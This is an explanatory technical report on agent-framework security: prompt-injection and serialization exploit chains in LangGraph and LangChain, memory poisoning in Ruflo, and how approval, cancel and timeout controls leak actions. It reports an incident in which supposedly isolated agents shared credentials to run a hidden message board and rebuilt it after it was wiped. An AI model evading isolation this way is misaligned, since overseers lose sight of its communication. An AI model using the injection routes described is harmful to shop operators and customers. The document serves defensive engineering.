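Airlock also did better than the built-in stop controls of A2A and LangGraph, and total running time stayed within 8.5% of A2A's.

A second experiment used real lamps and six combinations of language models. Agents prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar that contained one corrupted booking. The model that read the booking accepted it in every run with a fault. Without containment, the agents carried out 60 wrong actions after the alert in runs with Qwen and 75 in runs with the other models, compared with none with Airlock. Full quarantine stopped the assistant from answering users' questions, while the optimized cut let it answer five of six correctly.

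These results depend on an alert being raised, and in the comparison runs the test harness supplied an accurate one. Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or its limits, but a $900 refund by an agent with refund permission would trigger neither detector. Airlock cannot reverse actions that finished before the alert, and it does not remove bad data from an agent's memory. At a larger scale, with 63 simulated sites, its central record fell up to 91 seconds behind, and only 1 of 22 runs was free of bad actions after the alert.

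The record is complete only if agents have no other way to communicate. Zhan and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents meant to be isolated from one another shared credentials for a software package store and used it as a message board. After staff wiped the store, newly started agents built another board, on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Airlock's runtime therefore gives agents no device or messaging credentials of their own, so they must ask the local program to act for them.

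## Saving and reloading an agent's state

Airlock can pause every agent that used a misread price, but the price stays in whatever those agents have saved. Most agents save some state. For example, the shop's agent may ask for approval of a refund at 11 p.m. and get the manager's answer at 8 a.m. The program may restart in between, so the framework saves the run's state to storage and loads it again in the morning. Anyone who can change the stored copy overnight can change what the agent does next. With some frameworks, they could also run their own code on the shop's server.

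### What frameworks store

LangGraph saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state, after each step of the graph. As LangChain explains, this lets a person inspect a paused run before approving it, and lets a crashed run restart from its last successful step. A developer can also return to an earlier checkpoint and replay the run from there, but this repeats any tool calls made after that checkpoint. Each checkpoint belongs to one thread, such as a conversation with one customer. Facts the agent should remember across threads go into a separate long-term store.

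| Stored data | Why the agent needs it | Whose input shapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | To continue a conversation | Anyone whose text the agent reads |
| Graph state, such as an order number and price | To restart after a crash | The graph's steps and the models they call |
| Pending approvals | To wait for a person's answer | The model that requested the call, and the person who answers |
| Long-term memory | To use facts from earlier conversations | Any agent that can save memories, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads |

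Anyone with write access to the database can change all four. They could raise a pending refund from $30 to $900 without knowing anything about the framework's code.

Applications can also edit saved runs. LangGraph's `update_state` function adds a checkpoint with changed values, and the caller can choose which node the change appears to come from. This choice affects which node runs next. If the shop gave its clerks unrestricted use of the function, a clerk could enter a change as if it came from the price check, and the run could continue straight to the refund.

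### How loading data can run code

A running program keeps its data in objects, which disappear when the program stops. Serialization turns an object into text or bytes that the program can store, and deserialization rebuilds the object later. Numbers, text and lists are easy to store in a plain format such as JSON:

```
{"order": 4417, "amount": 30}
```

JSON has no type for a date or for a class that the developer wrote. A serializer can get around this by storing instructions for rebuilding the object:

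```
{"module": "datetime", "function": "date", "arguments": [2026, 7, 3]}
```

The loader imports the module named in the stored data and calls the named function with the stored arguments. If it accepts any name, whoever wrote the data can choose a function that runs shell commands. The call happens during loading, before the agent takes its next step, so neither an approval gate nor a price check can stop it.

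Python's pickle format has the same weakness, but LangGraph uses it only if the developer enables it. LangGraph normally stores checkpoints in msgpack, a compact binary format, and has extended it with instructions for rebuilding Python objects.

### From a search filter to code on the server

On June 11, 2026, the security company Check Point published an attack that reached this loader through a search filter. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, describes two flaws that an attacker could combine. Suppose the shop has a web page where customers can search the history of their support conversations, and the page lets them choose which field to search:

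1. The page passes the customer's filter to LangGraph's `get_state_history()` function.
2. LangGraph builds a query in SQL, the language of most databases. It passes the value that the customer is searching for separately, which is safe, but copies the field's name straight into the query. A specially written name can therefore add commands of its own. This is the first flaw, CVE-2025-67644.
3. The added commands make the database return an invented row, which contains a checkpoint that the attacker wrote.
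4. LangGraph loads this checkpoint like any other. The loader calls whichever function the checkpoint names, so the attacker's code runs on the server. This is the second flaw, CVE-2026-28277.

Check Point notes that a compromised server gives the attacker everything the agent can use, including API keys, past conversations and connected customer records.

The attack works only if the shop runs LangGraph itself, stores checkpoints in SQLite (a database kept in a single file), and lets outsiders choose the names of the fields in the filter. LangChain recommends SQLite for experiments and local work. Its hosted service, LangSmith Deployment, uses PostgreSQL instead and does not let customers substitute their own checkpoint storage. Porat notes that LangGraph has more than 50 million downloads a month, but far fewer applications are likely to meet all three conditions.

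The maintainers' advisory, *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (GitHub, 2025), adds that people who can choose arbitrary field names probably already have permission to query the database. That may be true of developers using an internal tool, but not of the shop's customers, who should see only their own conversations.

| Flaw | Affected part | What the attacker needed | Fixed version |
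|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 | SQLite checkpoints | Control of a filter's field names | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1, December 2025 |
| CVE-2026-27022 | Redis checkpoints, JavaScript | Control of a filter's field names or values | `@langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis` 1.0.2, February 2026 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | Loading of msgpack checkpoints | A way to supply a false checkpoint | `langgraph` 1.0.10, March 2026, with strict mode on |
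| CVE-2026-48775 | Loading of JSON checkpoints | Write access to stored checkpoints | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.1.1 |

The Redis flaw has a similar cause. GitHub's *RediSearch Query Injection in @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis* (2026) describes how an attacker could make a search return every user's threads, but it does not describe code running on the server. The flaw was easier to reach than the SQLite one, however, because the package also failed to protect filter values. A search page with a fixed list of fields would therefore have been safe with SQLite but not with Redis.

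### A repair that developers have to switch on

Check Point lists all three flaws as patched, but the fix for CVE-2026-28277 does little by default. GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026) explains that the loader now logs a warning about an unregistered type but still rebuilds the object. To block unregistered types, developers must set `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` to true or supply their own list of permitted types. According to the log message that sog quotes in *How to register type in langgraph*, a future version will block unregistered types. LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026), released on November 14, still allows any type by default, with instructions for developers to turn on strict mode in new applications.

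In strict mode, the loader accepts only a short list of safe types, such as dates and decimal numbers. LangGraph adds the types the developer declared for the graph's state, so a manual list should be unnecessary for many applications. But some third-party checkpoint stores don't support this list, and LangGraph may skip the check and only log a warning. A developer's own loading code can also bypass the check.

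The maintainers regard the unsafe loader as a secondary problem, because an attacker normally needs write access to the checkpoints, and anyone with that access has already caused a serious incident. Porat's attack weakens this argument because the attacker stored nothing in the database and only had to influence a query that read from it. The SQLite patch blocked this attack three months before the advisory on the loader appeared, but another injection flaw could make a similar attack possible.

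A second unsafe path in the same loader became public in July. PyPA's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026) describes CVE-2026-48775, which let JSON checkpoints make the loader run code too. The loader was the default for both PostgreSQL and SQLite, so choosing PostgreSQL avoids the SQLite injection but does not make altered checkpoints safe to load.

### When a model's reply becomes a trusted object

An attacker could exploit another flaw, CVE-2025-68664, without access to a database or a search page. LangChain marks the objects it serializes with a reserved key, `lc`. If ordinary data contains the same key, the serializer has to escape it to show that it is only data. Until December 2025, LangChain's `dumps()` and `dumpd()` functions did not do this, so a program that reloaded the data treated anything with that key as one of LangChain's own objects.

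The maintainers' GitHub advisory, *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), identifies the model's reply as the most common attack route. A reply has fields for extra details, such as `additional_kwargs`, and a hostile email could cause the shop's model to put a structure with the reserved key into one of them. Some of LangChain's streaming functions serialize and reload replies internally, so the flaw could affect developers who had never called `dumps()` themselves.

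One type of LangChain object represents a secret by the name of the environment variable that holds it, so the saved data does not have to include the secret itself. When loading such an object, LangChain by default looked up the variable and filled in its value. An attacker who inserted one of these objects could therefore make LangChain copy the shop's payment key into the reloaded reply. The attacker would still need a way to see that reply, for example through a chat page that displays the extra fields. The flaw also let an attacker create objects from LangChain's approved packages, including some that open files or make network calls when created.

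Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of `langchain-core` escape the reserved key. They also stop filling in secrets by default, restrict which classes the loader may rebuild, and block a type of text template that can run code. These changes break some existing programs, but the old defaults were too dangerous to keep.

The first repair was incomplete. In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) reported that some older LangChain functions still let the loader rebuild any of LangChain's serializable classes. A related flaw let some structures bypass the new escaping. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fixed both. Applications that reduce each request to plain text before passing it to LangChain were unlikely to be exposed. The shop can easily do this because the body of an email is already text.

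### Memories that survive a patch

A false record can do harm even if the loader handles it safely. Suppose the hostile email claims that this customer qualifies for refunds of up to $900, and the agent saves this to its long-term memory. A month later, the customer sends an ordinary complaint. The framework retrieves the memory and adds it to the request, and the model may try to refund $900. Filtering the new email doesn't prevent this, because the false claim is in the memory.

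Deleting the original conversation doesn't remove a memory saved from it, because the memory is stored separately. LangChain describes LangGraph's long-term store as separate from the graph's state, so returning to an earlier checkpoint also leaves the memory in place.

A flaw in Ruflo (formerly Claude Flow), an open-source platform for running groups of coding agents, shows how this complicates recovery from an attack. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail*, Ruflo's default installation exposed a tool-calling server that required no login. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could open a shell in its container, read the keys for AI services, and write to AgentDB, the database where Ruflo stores patterns its agents have learned. SecurityWeek reports that false patterns there could alter the agents' output for every user.

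The security company Noma Security reported the flaw on June 30, 2026, and Ruflo released a fix within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026). The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Version 3.16.3 closed the open server, but it could not identify which patterns an attacker had planted. Synack's *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* quotes Ruflo's guidance: "A patched redeploy alone does NOT undo poisoning."

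Ruflo told users who might be affected to search AgentDB for false entries and remove them, replace their keys, and check a second database for tampering. Replacing keys is simple, but false entries are hard to find because a planted pattern can look just like one an agent learned from real work. If the operator has no record of where each entry came from, the safest option may be to restore a backup from before the attack and lose everything the agents have learned since.

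Cisco warns that a coding agent with poisoned memory could put passwords into finished software and weaken security across a project. Those changes would remain in the code even after someone deleted the false memory.

### Designing safer storage

The simplest protection is to store only plain data and have the application's own code rebuild any objects it needs. For the refund, that means saving an order number and an amount. Using JSON is not enough, because a loader can still turn structured data into objects, as happened in both the `lc` flaw and the flaw that PyPA describes. The loader must not use the saved data to determine which kinds of objects to build.

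If an application needs to save richer objects, the loader should accept only listed types. Microsoft Agent Framework uses pickle for some objects, but by default it loads only basic Python types and the framework's own types. Anything else causes an error unless the developer has added it to the list. The framework originally applied this restriction to checkpoints in files but not to those in Azure's Cosmos database. In April 2026, Microsoft announced the same default for Cosmos, as a change that could break existing applications. Microsoft's default is better than LangGraph's because a developer who forgets to list a type gets an error in testing instead of a hidden risk.

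A list of allowed types doesn't stop someone from changing a value from 30 to 900, since both are numbers. To detect such changes, the server can sign each checkpoint, as it can tool calls, and check the signature before loading. This would have stopped Porat's attack, because the attacker could not have signed the invented row. The signature should also cover the thread and the checkpoint's position in it. Otherwise, someone with database access could copy an approved refund into another customer's thread.

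A signature check doesn't protect against harmful data that the application saves itself. LangChain would have signed the model's reply with the reserved key inside it, and the shop's server would sign the false memory about the $900 limit. The shop should therefore repeat its price check after every reload, using the order database instead of the saved price.

For memories, the framework can record where each one came from:

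```
{"text": "Customer 2093 qualifies for refunds up to $900",
 "source": "email 8812", "saved_by": "reader agent",
 "date": "2026-07-03"}
```

Ordinary code should record each memory's source, because a model that has followed a hostile email might name the manager instead. If the agent later combines several memories into a summary, it should list all their sources. The shop can then find and delete everything that came from email 8812. A system such as FIDES could also treat the memory as untrusted whenever an agent reads it, as it would the email.

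Separate stores limit how far a false record can spread. The shop's refund policy should be in a file that no agent can change, and each customer's memories should be available only in that customer's conversations. An attacker could then mislead the agent about one account but not all of them. The program that writes checkpoints and the one that writes memories should also use different database logins, so that a flaw in one program does not expose the other's data.

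Passwords and API keys should stay out of the agent's state. By default, LangGraph saves the full state at every step, so a payment key stored there would end up in every checkpoint. The Redis flaw could then have let another customer read it through a search page. If `issue_refund` is the only function that can read the key, and it never returns the key, the checkpoints contain nothing an attacker could use to make another payment.

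## Pausing, cancelling and timing out a run

Even if an approval request is saved safely overnight, other parts of the run may continue while the manager decides, leaving the shop unprotected. A Cancel button and a time limit have the same weakness, because the framework may report that the run has stopped while a refund is still on its way to the payment provider.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets out what an operator expects of these controls as four rules:

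1. While a run waits for approval, no gated action happens, meaning no action that is supposed to wait for a person.
2. A rejected action never happens.
3. A resumed run does not repeat an effect.
4. Once the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout, no further effect of that run lands.

An action "happens" when the tool can no longer take it back. For a refund, that is when the payment provider receives the request. The four rules cover only safety, so a framework that held every refund forever would satisfy them.

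### Six frameworks, tested without a model

In July 2026, Khan, an independent researcher, published tests of these rules on six frameworks. Each test is a small program in which ordinary functions replace the agent, so the result depends only on the framework. The tool's effect is a line in a log, written exactly when the action becomes irreversible. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a violation, and the results were the same in at least three separate environments.

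| Framework and version | Action beside an approval pause | Resume | Cancel, tool on a worker thread | Cancel, asynchronous tool | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Runs during the pause | Repeats the effect | Effect lands late | Clean | Effect lands late |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Runs during the pause | Clean | Effect lands late | No result | Clean |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Runs during the pause | Clean | Effect lands late | Clean | Effect lands late |
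| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Runs during the pause | Clean | Effect lands late | Clean | Clean, or refused at setup |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No approval pause to test | No result | Effect lands late | No result | Effect lands, then the error appears |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Runs during the pause | Repeats the effect | Not applicable | Effect lands late | Effect lands late |

CrewAI's built-in human review happens after a tool has run, so it has no pause that another action could bypass. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run in these versions, so Khan set the deadline in the surrounding program.

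### An action beside the pause

A customer asks for a refund and a replacement mug, and the model's reply contains a tool call for each. The developer has set the refund to pause for approval and assumes the whole run will wait.

```
11:00:00  The model requests issue_refund and send_replacement
11:00:01  The framework pauses the refund and asks the manager
11:00:01  send_replacement runs, and the warehouse gets the order
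11:04:00  The manager rejects the request
```

The manager's rejection stops the refund, but the action involving the mug has already finished. Khan calls this a sibling leak because the pause holds only its own branch of the work, not the branch next to it. All five frameworks with an approval pause had this leak, although they use four quite different methods to schedule work. A faster answer from the manager would not prevent it, because the neighboring action finishes within the step that raised the pause, before the framework returns control to any program that could deliver an answer.

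Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows with one approval each. All 577 effects scheduled in the same step as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 363 effects that came after the approval on its own path did, nor did any of the 331 on other paths that LangGraph had scheduled for a later step. A developer can therefore avoid the leak by placing every consequential action behind the approval. Developers are at risk if they expect one pause to freeze everything, which is a natural reading of the documentation's phrase "pause graph execution at specific points".

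### An effect that happens twice

The second failure can occur without parallel work. For example, a single LangGraph node might refund $30 and then request the manager's approval for a $20 apology voucher.

```
10:00  The node refunds $30
10:00  The node asks for approval of the voucher, and the run pauses
10:20  The manager approves
10:20  LangGraph starts the node again from its first line
10:20  The node refunds another $30
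10:21  The node issues the voucher
```

When a paused run resumes, LangGraph restarts the paused node from the beginning in both Python and JavaScript, so a refund issued earlier in that node is issued again. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK keep the finished work and don't repeat it. LangGraph doesn't rerun nodes that finished before the pause, so putting the refund in its own node, before the one that pauses, prevents the repeat. An idempotency key on the refund is a useful second protection.

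A crash can cause a similar repeat. Khan reported to LangGraph's maintainers that, under one storage setting, a finished task's results may not reach storage before the next checkpoint. After the same simulated crash, one machine ran the node again and duplicated its effects, while another did not. Several other developers reproduced the duplication.

### Effects that land after a stop

A refund function often waits for the payment provider's reply. If the framework runs that function on a worker thread, cancelling the run can go like this:

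```
14:00:00  issue_refund starts on a worker thread
14:00:02  A clerk presses Cancel
14:00:02  The framework reports that the run is cancelled
14:00:05  The thread finishes, and the customer receives $30
```

Khan calls the late refund an orphan. Python can interrupt an asynchronous function at the next point where the function waits, but it cannot interrupt a thread in the same way. In JavaScript, even asynchronous functions keep running, because the language has no way to interrupt a promise (its object for an unfinished result). Two refund tools with the same logic can therefore respond differently to Cancel, and the clerk's screen would not show why. If the clerk believes the report and later issues the refund by hand, the customer gets both refunds, $60 in total.

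A time limit can fail in the same way:

```
15:00:00  issue_refund starts, with a limit of 10 seconds
15:00:10  The application receives a timeout error
15:00:14  The payment provider completes the refund
```

An application that treats the error as proof of failure will probably try again and pay twice. CrewAI kept its caller waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only after the tool's action had taken effect. OpenAI's SDK rejected time limits on synchronous tools. OpenAI's design is better because the developer learns about the problem while writing the program.

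Some developers would respond by moving to a durable-execution engine, which records each finished step so that a long job can survive a crash. Khan ran the same tests on one widely used engine, Temporal. Temporal did not repeat the finished effect, but the other failures remained. According to its documentation, Temporal stops a running task only if that task regularly checks in.

### How often models trigger the leak

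The sibling leak occurs only when a model requests several tools at once. Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two read-only tools, and ran each task 100 times per model. The first column of results covers the runs in which the model requested the consequential tool, and gives the share in which it requested a read-only tool at the same time. For the second column, Khan took three tasks that tend to produce this pattern and passed the models' live replies to LangGraph.

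| Model | Both kinds of tool in one reply | Leaks in live runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not run |
| DeepSeek (a different version in each test) | 0% | 0 of 300 |

Of 1,200 live runs, 215 leaked, including every run in which the model combined the calls. But Khan's test graph put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on the other, so a reply that combined the calls was bound to leak. If the shop attaches the approval to `issue_refund` itself, the same reply lets only the harmless look-up through. The live runs confirm how the leak works, but they don't measure how often a correctly placed approval fails.

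The pattern did not appear in more natural work. On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines, Khan recorded 431 model turns with tool calls from GPT-4o and Claude. Of these, 71 included a consequential call, and none of those also included a harmless read. The models usually gathered information first, then acted one step at a time.

Two consequential calls in one reply are a bigger worry, because requiring approval for one does not pause the other. GPT-4o did this in 9 of its 52 consequential turns on τ-bench, while Claude never did. Khan then gave GPT-4o five jobs that each needed two consequential actions, such as deploying software and announcing it. The model requested both at once in all 500 runs. Many ordinary jobs need at least two consequential actions, including 45 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks.

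An attacker can also produce the pattern on purpose. Khan planted a refund instruction in a support ticket and ran each of four models on it 100 times. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside look-ups in 95 runs, Llama 3.3 in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. All 121 of these replies leaked in a graph with the same arrangement of branches. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, so current models may behave quite differently, but a framework that leaks will do so with any model that combines the calls.

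Khan also found 13 public reports of such failures in the issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern repeated work after a resume, five concern parallel approvals and two concern cancellation. None of the parallel approval reports describes an action that ran while someone was deciding, so the sibling leak has no confirmed public case. Khan points out that an operator might never learn that the action came before the rejection, which is plausible but not evidence that such cases exist.

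### Defect or design choice

Some of this behavior is defensible. LangGraph's documentation states that a node restarts from its beginning. Parallel branches are meant to let one proceed while another waits, and freezing all of them at every approval would slow agents down. CrewAI chose to have people review work after it is done.

Khan argues that the controls do less than their names and documentation lead operators to expect, but does not insist that these behaviors are bugs. The argument that they are not bugs is fairly strong for the repeated effect, because a developer who reads the documentation can arrange the nodes safely. It is weaker for the sibling leak, since Khan found no framework documentation that warns of it. A LangGraph maintainer has also filed an issue about a related gap, in which a node with two pending approvals runs again after a person answers only one of them, so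 the maintainers evidently see at least this part as unfinished.

The languages that agent frameworks run on limit how they can cancel a run, but the frameworks could still report the run's status accurately. A message such as "Cancellation requested, one refund still running" would keep a clerk from issuing the refund twice, and it requires no new way to stop a thread.

### SoundGate

Khan argues that a framework with parallel actions has only three options. It can make every action in a step wait for all of that step's approvals, let some actions leak, or make each action get permission from a component that the step's schedule does not control. Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, takes the last option, using a small program that runs in its own process outside the framework.

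A wrapper around each consequential tool sends SoundGate the run's identifier, a key that names the action (such as `refund:4417`), and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
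4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.

Otherwise SoundGate releases the action, and the tool contacts the payment provider only after that. The checks enforce rules 4, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. A thread that is still running after a cancellation can finish its calculations, but SoundGate blocks any action it attempts. Look-ups continue during a pause because they don't need to go through SoundGate.

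In Khan's tests, SoundGate stopped every violation found in the six frameworks, and none of the 1,200 live runs leaked when their actions went through it. The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript. Developers have to choose the keys carefully, because a key that changes with each attempt defeats the duplicate check, and the key `refund:4417` would also block a second, legitimate refund on the same order within the run.

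SoundGate risks missing an action rather than repeating it. If the shop's program crashes after SoundGate releases the refund but before the payment provider receives it, SoundGate will block the next attempt as a duplicate. The customer then gets no refund until someone checks with the provider.

Khan proved the four properties for a mathematical model of SoundGate's decision logic, and a model checker searched about 75 million states of that model without finding a violation. The proofs do not cover the running program. To check that the program matches the model, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations through both, and the results never differed. The work exposed two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice. This verification is unusually thorough for an agent tool, although Khan wrote both the tests and the repair.

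In 20 τ-bench episodes, SoundGate released all 20 of the agent's writes and added a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds per write. Khan had every write approved immediately, so this small test measures the delay SoundGate adds, not the wait for a person. A mode that saves each decision to disk before replying takes roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds, still much less than a model turn takes.

SoundGate protects only the actions that pass through it. If the developer forgets to wrap `send_replacement`, the mug still ships during the pause. Khan provides a program that searches the code for unwrapped tools, but it cannot find every indirect call. On Linux, the operating system can force a tool's network traffic through SoundGate by blocking all its other connections. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to act. Tools that act through shared files need further restrictions.

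If SoundGate is down, the wrappers refuse every action, so the agent can read but not act until someone restarts SoundGate. This is sensible for refunds. A shop with only one or two dangerous tools could get much of the same protection by making these checks inside `issue_refund`, using a database that the framework does not control.

### What the products offer

Zhan and colleagues, in their work on containing faults, compared built-in controls using official documentation and released software. The table gives the parts of their comparison that concern stopping a run.

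| Product | How to stop a run | How to block an action beforehand | Work already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.16 | Cancel one run or many | Approval pause, or a pause before or after a node | The worker stops, but a tool call may have started |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0 | Cancel a streamed run at once or after the turn | Tool approval and guardrails | Asynchronous tools stop when they next wait, and synchronous tools continue |
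| CrewAI 1.15.28 | No cancel control, only time and step limits | A hook before each tool call | Guardrails and human review come after execution |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Cancel a run or stop the runtime | Approval for running code, or a handler that drops messages | Asynchronous tools stop, and synchronous tools finish |
| Semantic Kernel 1.45.0 | Cancel a group of agents (experimental) | A filter on function calls | Agents that have received a message continue |
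| A2A SDK 1.2.3 | Cancel one task at a time | Nothing for the operator | Cancellation may fail |
| MCP SDK 2.3.0 | Cancel a request or a task | The user's application asks for consent | The server may ignore the cancellation |

The table's entry for OpenAI's SDK matches Khan's finding about synchronous tools. The table lists an approval pause for LangGraph but omits that neighboring actions continue during the pause, which only a test would reveal. The versions in the table are newer than the ones Khan tested, so some of those results may no longer hold. CrewAI's hook can block a tool call before it runs, but some errors inside the hook let the call through.

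A2A and MCP have the weakest guarantees because the work runs on someone else's computer. According to the MCP specification, a server that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". After cancelling a delivery through the courier's MCP server, the shop should therefore ask the courier for the delivery's status.

### What a harness should do after Stop

Joshi sets five requirements for a Stop command. After the harness accepts it:

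- no tool starts and no request goes to the model
- the harness withdraws every open approval request
- any helper agents stop and report who stopped them
- the model later learns only what is true about the interrupted work
- the program runs its closing steps and exits with the correct status code

Crewroom passed tests of the first three but not the last two. In one test, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. In all three attempts, Crewroom immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect. The program then exited with the code for success. When Joshi instead crashed the whole engine, the command stopped too each time.

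A harness that checks for stop requests only once per step can start another tool between a request and the next check. It should check before every tool call and every model request, which adds little overhead. To end a running command, it also has to end all the programs that the command started.

If an approval request stays on the screen after a stop, a late click on "Allow" can still run the action. If the harness closes the request but reports this to the model as a refusal, the model may avoid an action that nobody objected to. Joshi recommends separate messages for a call that did not run, one that did not finish, and one that another agent stopped. For testing, Joshi stops a run in each of its phases and repeats the cases most likely to involve a race condition thirty times. One of Crewroom's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi never found the cause.

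### Settling approvals before anything runs

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an open-source runtime that handles tool calls in an order that should prevent the sibling leak within a single reply. When a reply contains several tool calls, the runtime first decides whether to allow each one, asking a person wherever its rules require it. It runs the approved calls only after it has all the answers. A rejected call never starts, and the model receives a message that the call was cancelled.

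In the earlier example, the replacement mug would wait until the manager had decided on the refund. Under this approach, Khan's first option, a harmless look-up in the same reply would wait too. The delay hardly matters for a support agent, since the customer is already waiting for the manager. Jin and colleagues present this as a design and claim no formal safety guarantees. They offer cancellation only where a tool supports it, so a refund on a worker thread could still go through late.

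For each call that runs, Agentao records the permission decision, the start and the end, in that order. An investigator who finds a start without an end would know that the call's outcome is uncertain. Agentao also records which agent started each helper and whether the helper finished, failed or was cancelled.

### Replacing a run instead of ending it

An operator often wants to change the work without ending it. If the manager types "refund the mug, but not the shipping" while the model is still writing, the harness drops the old request and sends a new one. Parts of the old reply may already be waiting in a queue between the model server and the harness.

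Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, tested cancellation in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Across 18 trials where a client dropped a request, 170 tokens from the old replies still arrived after the replacement. Such tokens could include the end of a tool call, which would complete a refund request that a manager had just changed. In another test, the new request waited 3.2 seconds for old work to reach a point where the server could stop it.

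The RETIRE system gives each attempt at a piece of work a version number. When an instruction changes, RETIRE first revokes the old version's permission to publish output, then passes any still-useful computation to the new version. The server checks the number again when it delivers output, so it discards leftover tokens from the old reply. In paired tests, compared with dropping the old request and starting from scratch, the combination of stopping old work quickly and reusing finished computation cut the time until the new reply began by a median of 17.1%.

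RETIRE controls the model's output and the server's stored computation, but not the tools. If the dispatcher has already received the old refund call, RETIRE cannot stop it. A framework could stop such calls by attaching the same version number to each tool call and refusing any with an old number, much as SoundGate refuses actions from a cancelled run.

### Asking the model to stop

When an operator types "stop" into the chat, the program treats it as a message to the model rather than a command. The message has no effect on a tool that is already running, and the model may misunderstand or ignore it. As Joshi explains, some harnesses hold new messages until the current turn ends, so the model would read "stop" only after finishing the work. A real Stop command has to bypass that queue and reach code that can refuse further calls.

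Models sometimes stop before taking an action even without such a command. On one of Khan's tasks, which involved a cancellation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made both look-ups and then replied without calling the consequential tool in 20 of 100 runs. This behaviour is useful, but it depends on the model and the wording of the task, and the operator cannot switch it on.

Researchers in AI safety have long studied whether an AI system would resist being switched off. Khan treats this as a separate problem from cancelling a run, because a model that accepts every instruction to stop can still have a refund in progress on a worker thread. Conversely, if a cancelled run can no longer get permission to act, a model that ignores the instruction to stop can keep requesting refunds, but those requests will not be carried out.

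### Effects that no stop can undo

Stopping a run can prevent an action only while the action is still under the shop's control. Once SoundGate has released a payment and the request is on its way, it is too late to cancel, even if the provider has not yet replied. LangGraph can return a run to an earlier state, but this changes only the program's record of what happened. It does not remove an email from the customer's inbox or recover a private file that the agent has sent to a stranger.

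Some actions happen in stages, so the shop has more than one chance to stop them. A card payment, for example, can begin with an authorization that reserves the money and end with a capture that takes it. SoundGate can treat each stage as a separate action. But if a person approves the authorization and then rejects the capture, the customer's money stays reserved until someone releases it.

Releasing that money is an example of compensation, a second action that reverses the effects of the first. Khan compares SoundGate with Atomix, a research system that delays effects that can wait and compensates for others when a run fails. Compensation can fail, and many actions cannot be reversed. For example, a second email can correct the first, but the customer has already read the first.

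The shop can give itself more time by putting refunds in a queue and sending them to the payment provider once an hour. Until the next batch leaves, a clerk can still delete the $900 refund. After that, the shop has to ask the customer to send the money back.

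## Flaws in framework code, packages and default settings

The hourly refund queue, the price check and most of the other controls described so far run on the shop's own server. An attacker who can run code on that server can skip them all and use the payment key directly. A bug in the framework alone can make this possible. Most known bugs of this kind are mistakes that web developers have dealt with for decades, but an agent reads text from strangers, which gives them new ways to exploit those bugs.

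### What published reports contain

LLMSmith, a 2024 study, was an early systematic search for such bugs. It found 19 flaws that let an attacker run code, spread across 11 frameworks and tools. *Security in the Wild* (Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu) notes that LLMSmith covered software from 2023, which has changed a good deal since.

In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues collected 221 flaws from 50 popular open-source agent projects, including LangChain, LlamaIndex and MetaGPT. They searched the CVE catalogue, the projects' advisories and their public issue lists, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Nearly three-quarters of the flaws were of high or critical severity.

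| Class of flaw | What an attacker can do | Flaws | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | Run code on the server | 48 | 9.24 |
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the intended folder | 39 | 8.15 |
| Weak login or permission checks | Act without logging in, or as someone else | 35 | 7.50 |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server fetch an address the attacker chose | 20 | 7.41 |
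| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in another user's browser | 20 | 6.73 |
| Denial of service | Crash or overload the server | 16 | 6.52 |
| SQL injection | Change a database query | 15 | 8.70 |
| Other | | 28 | |

Many of these flaws have little to do with agents. The largest group, 95 of the 221, was in the projects' user interfaces and had much the same causes as flaws in any other web application. Shen and colleagues class 82 flaws (37%) as specific to agents, because an attack has to go through the prompt, the model or the agent's store of outside documents.

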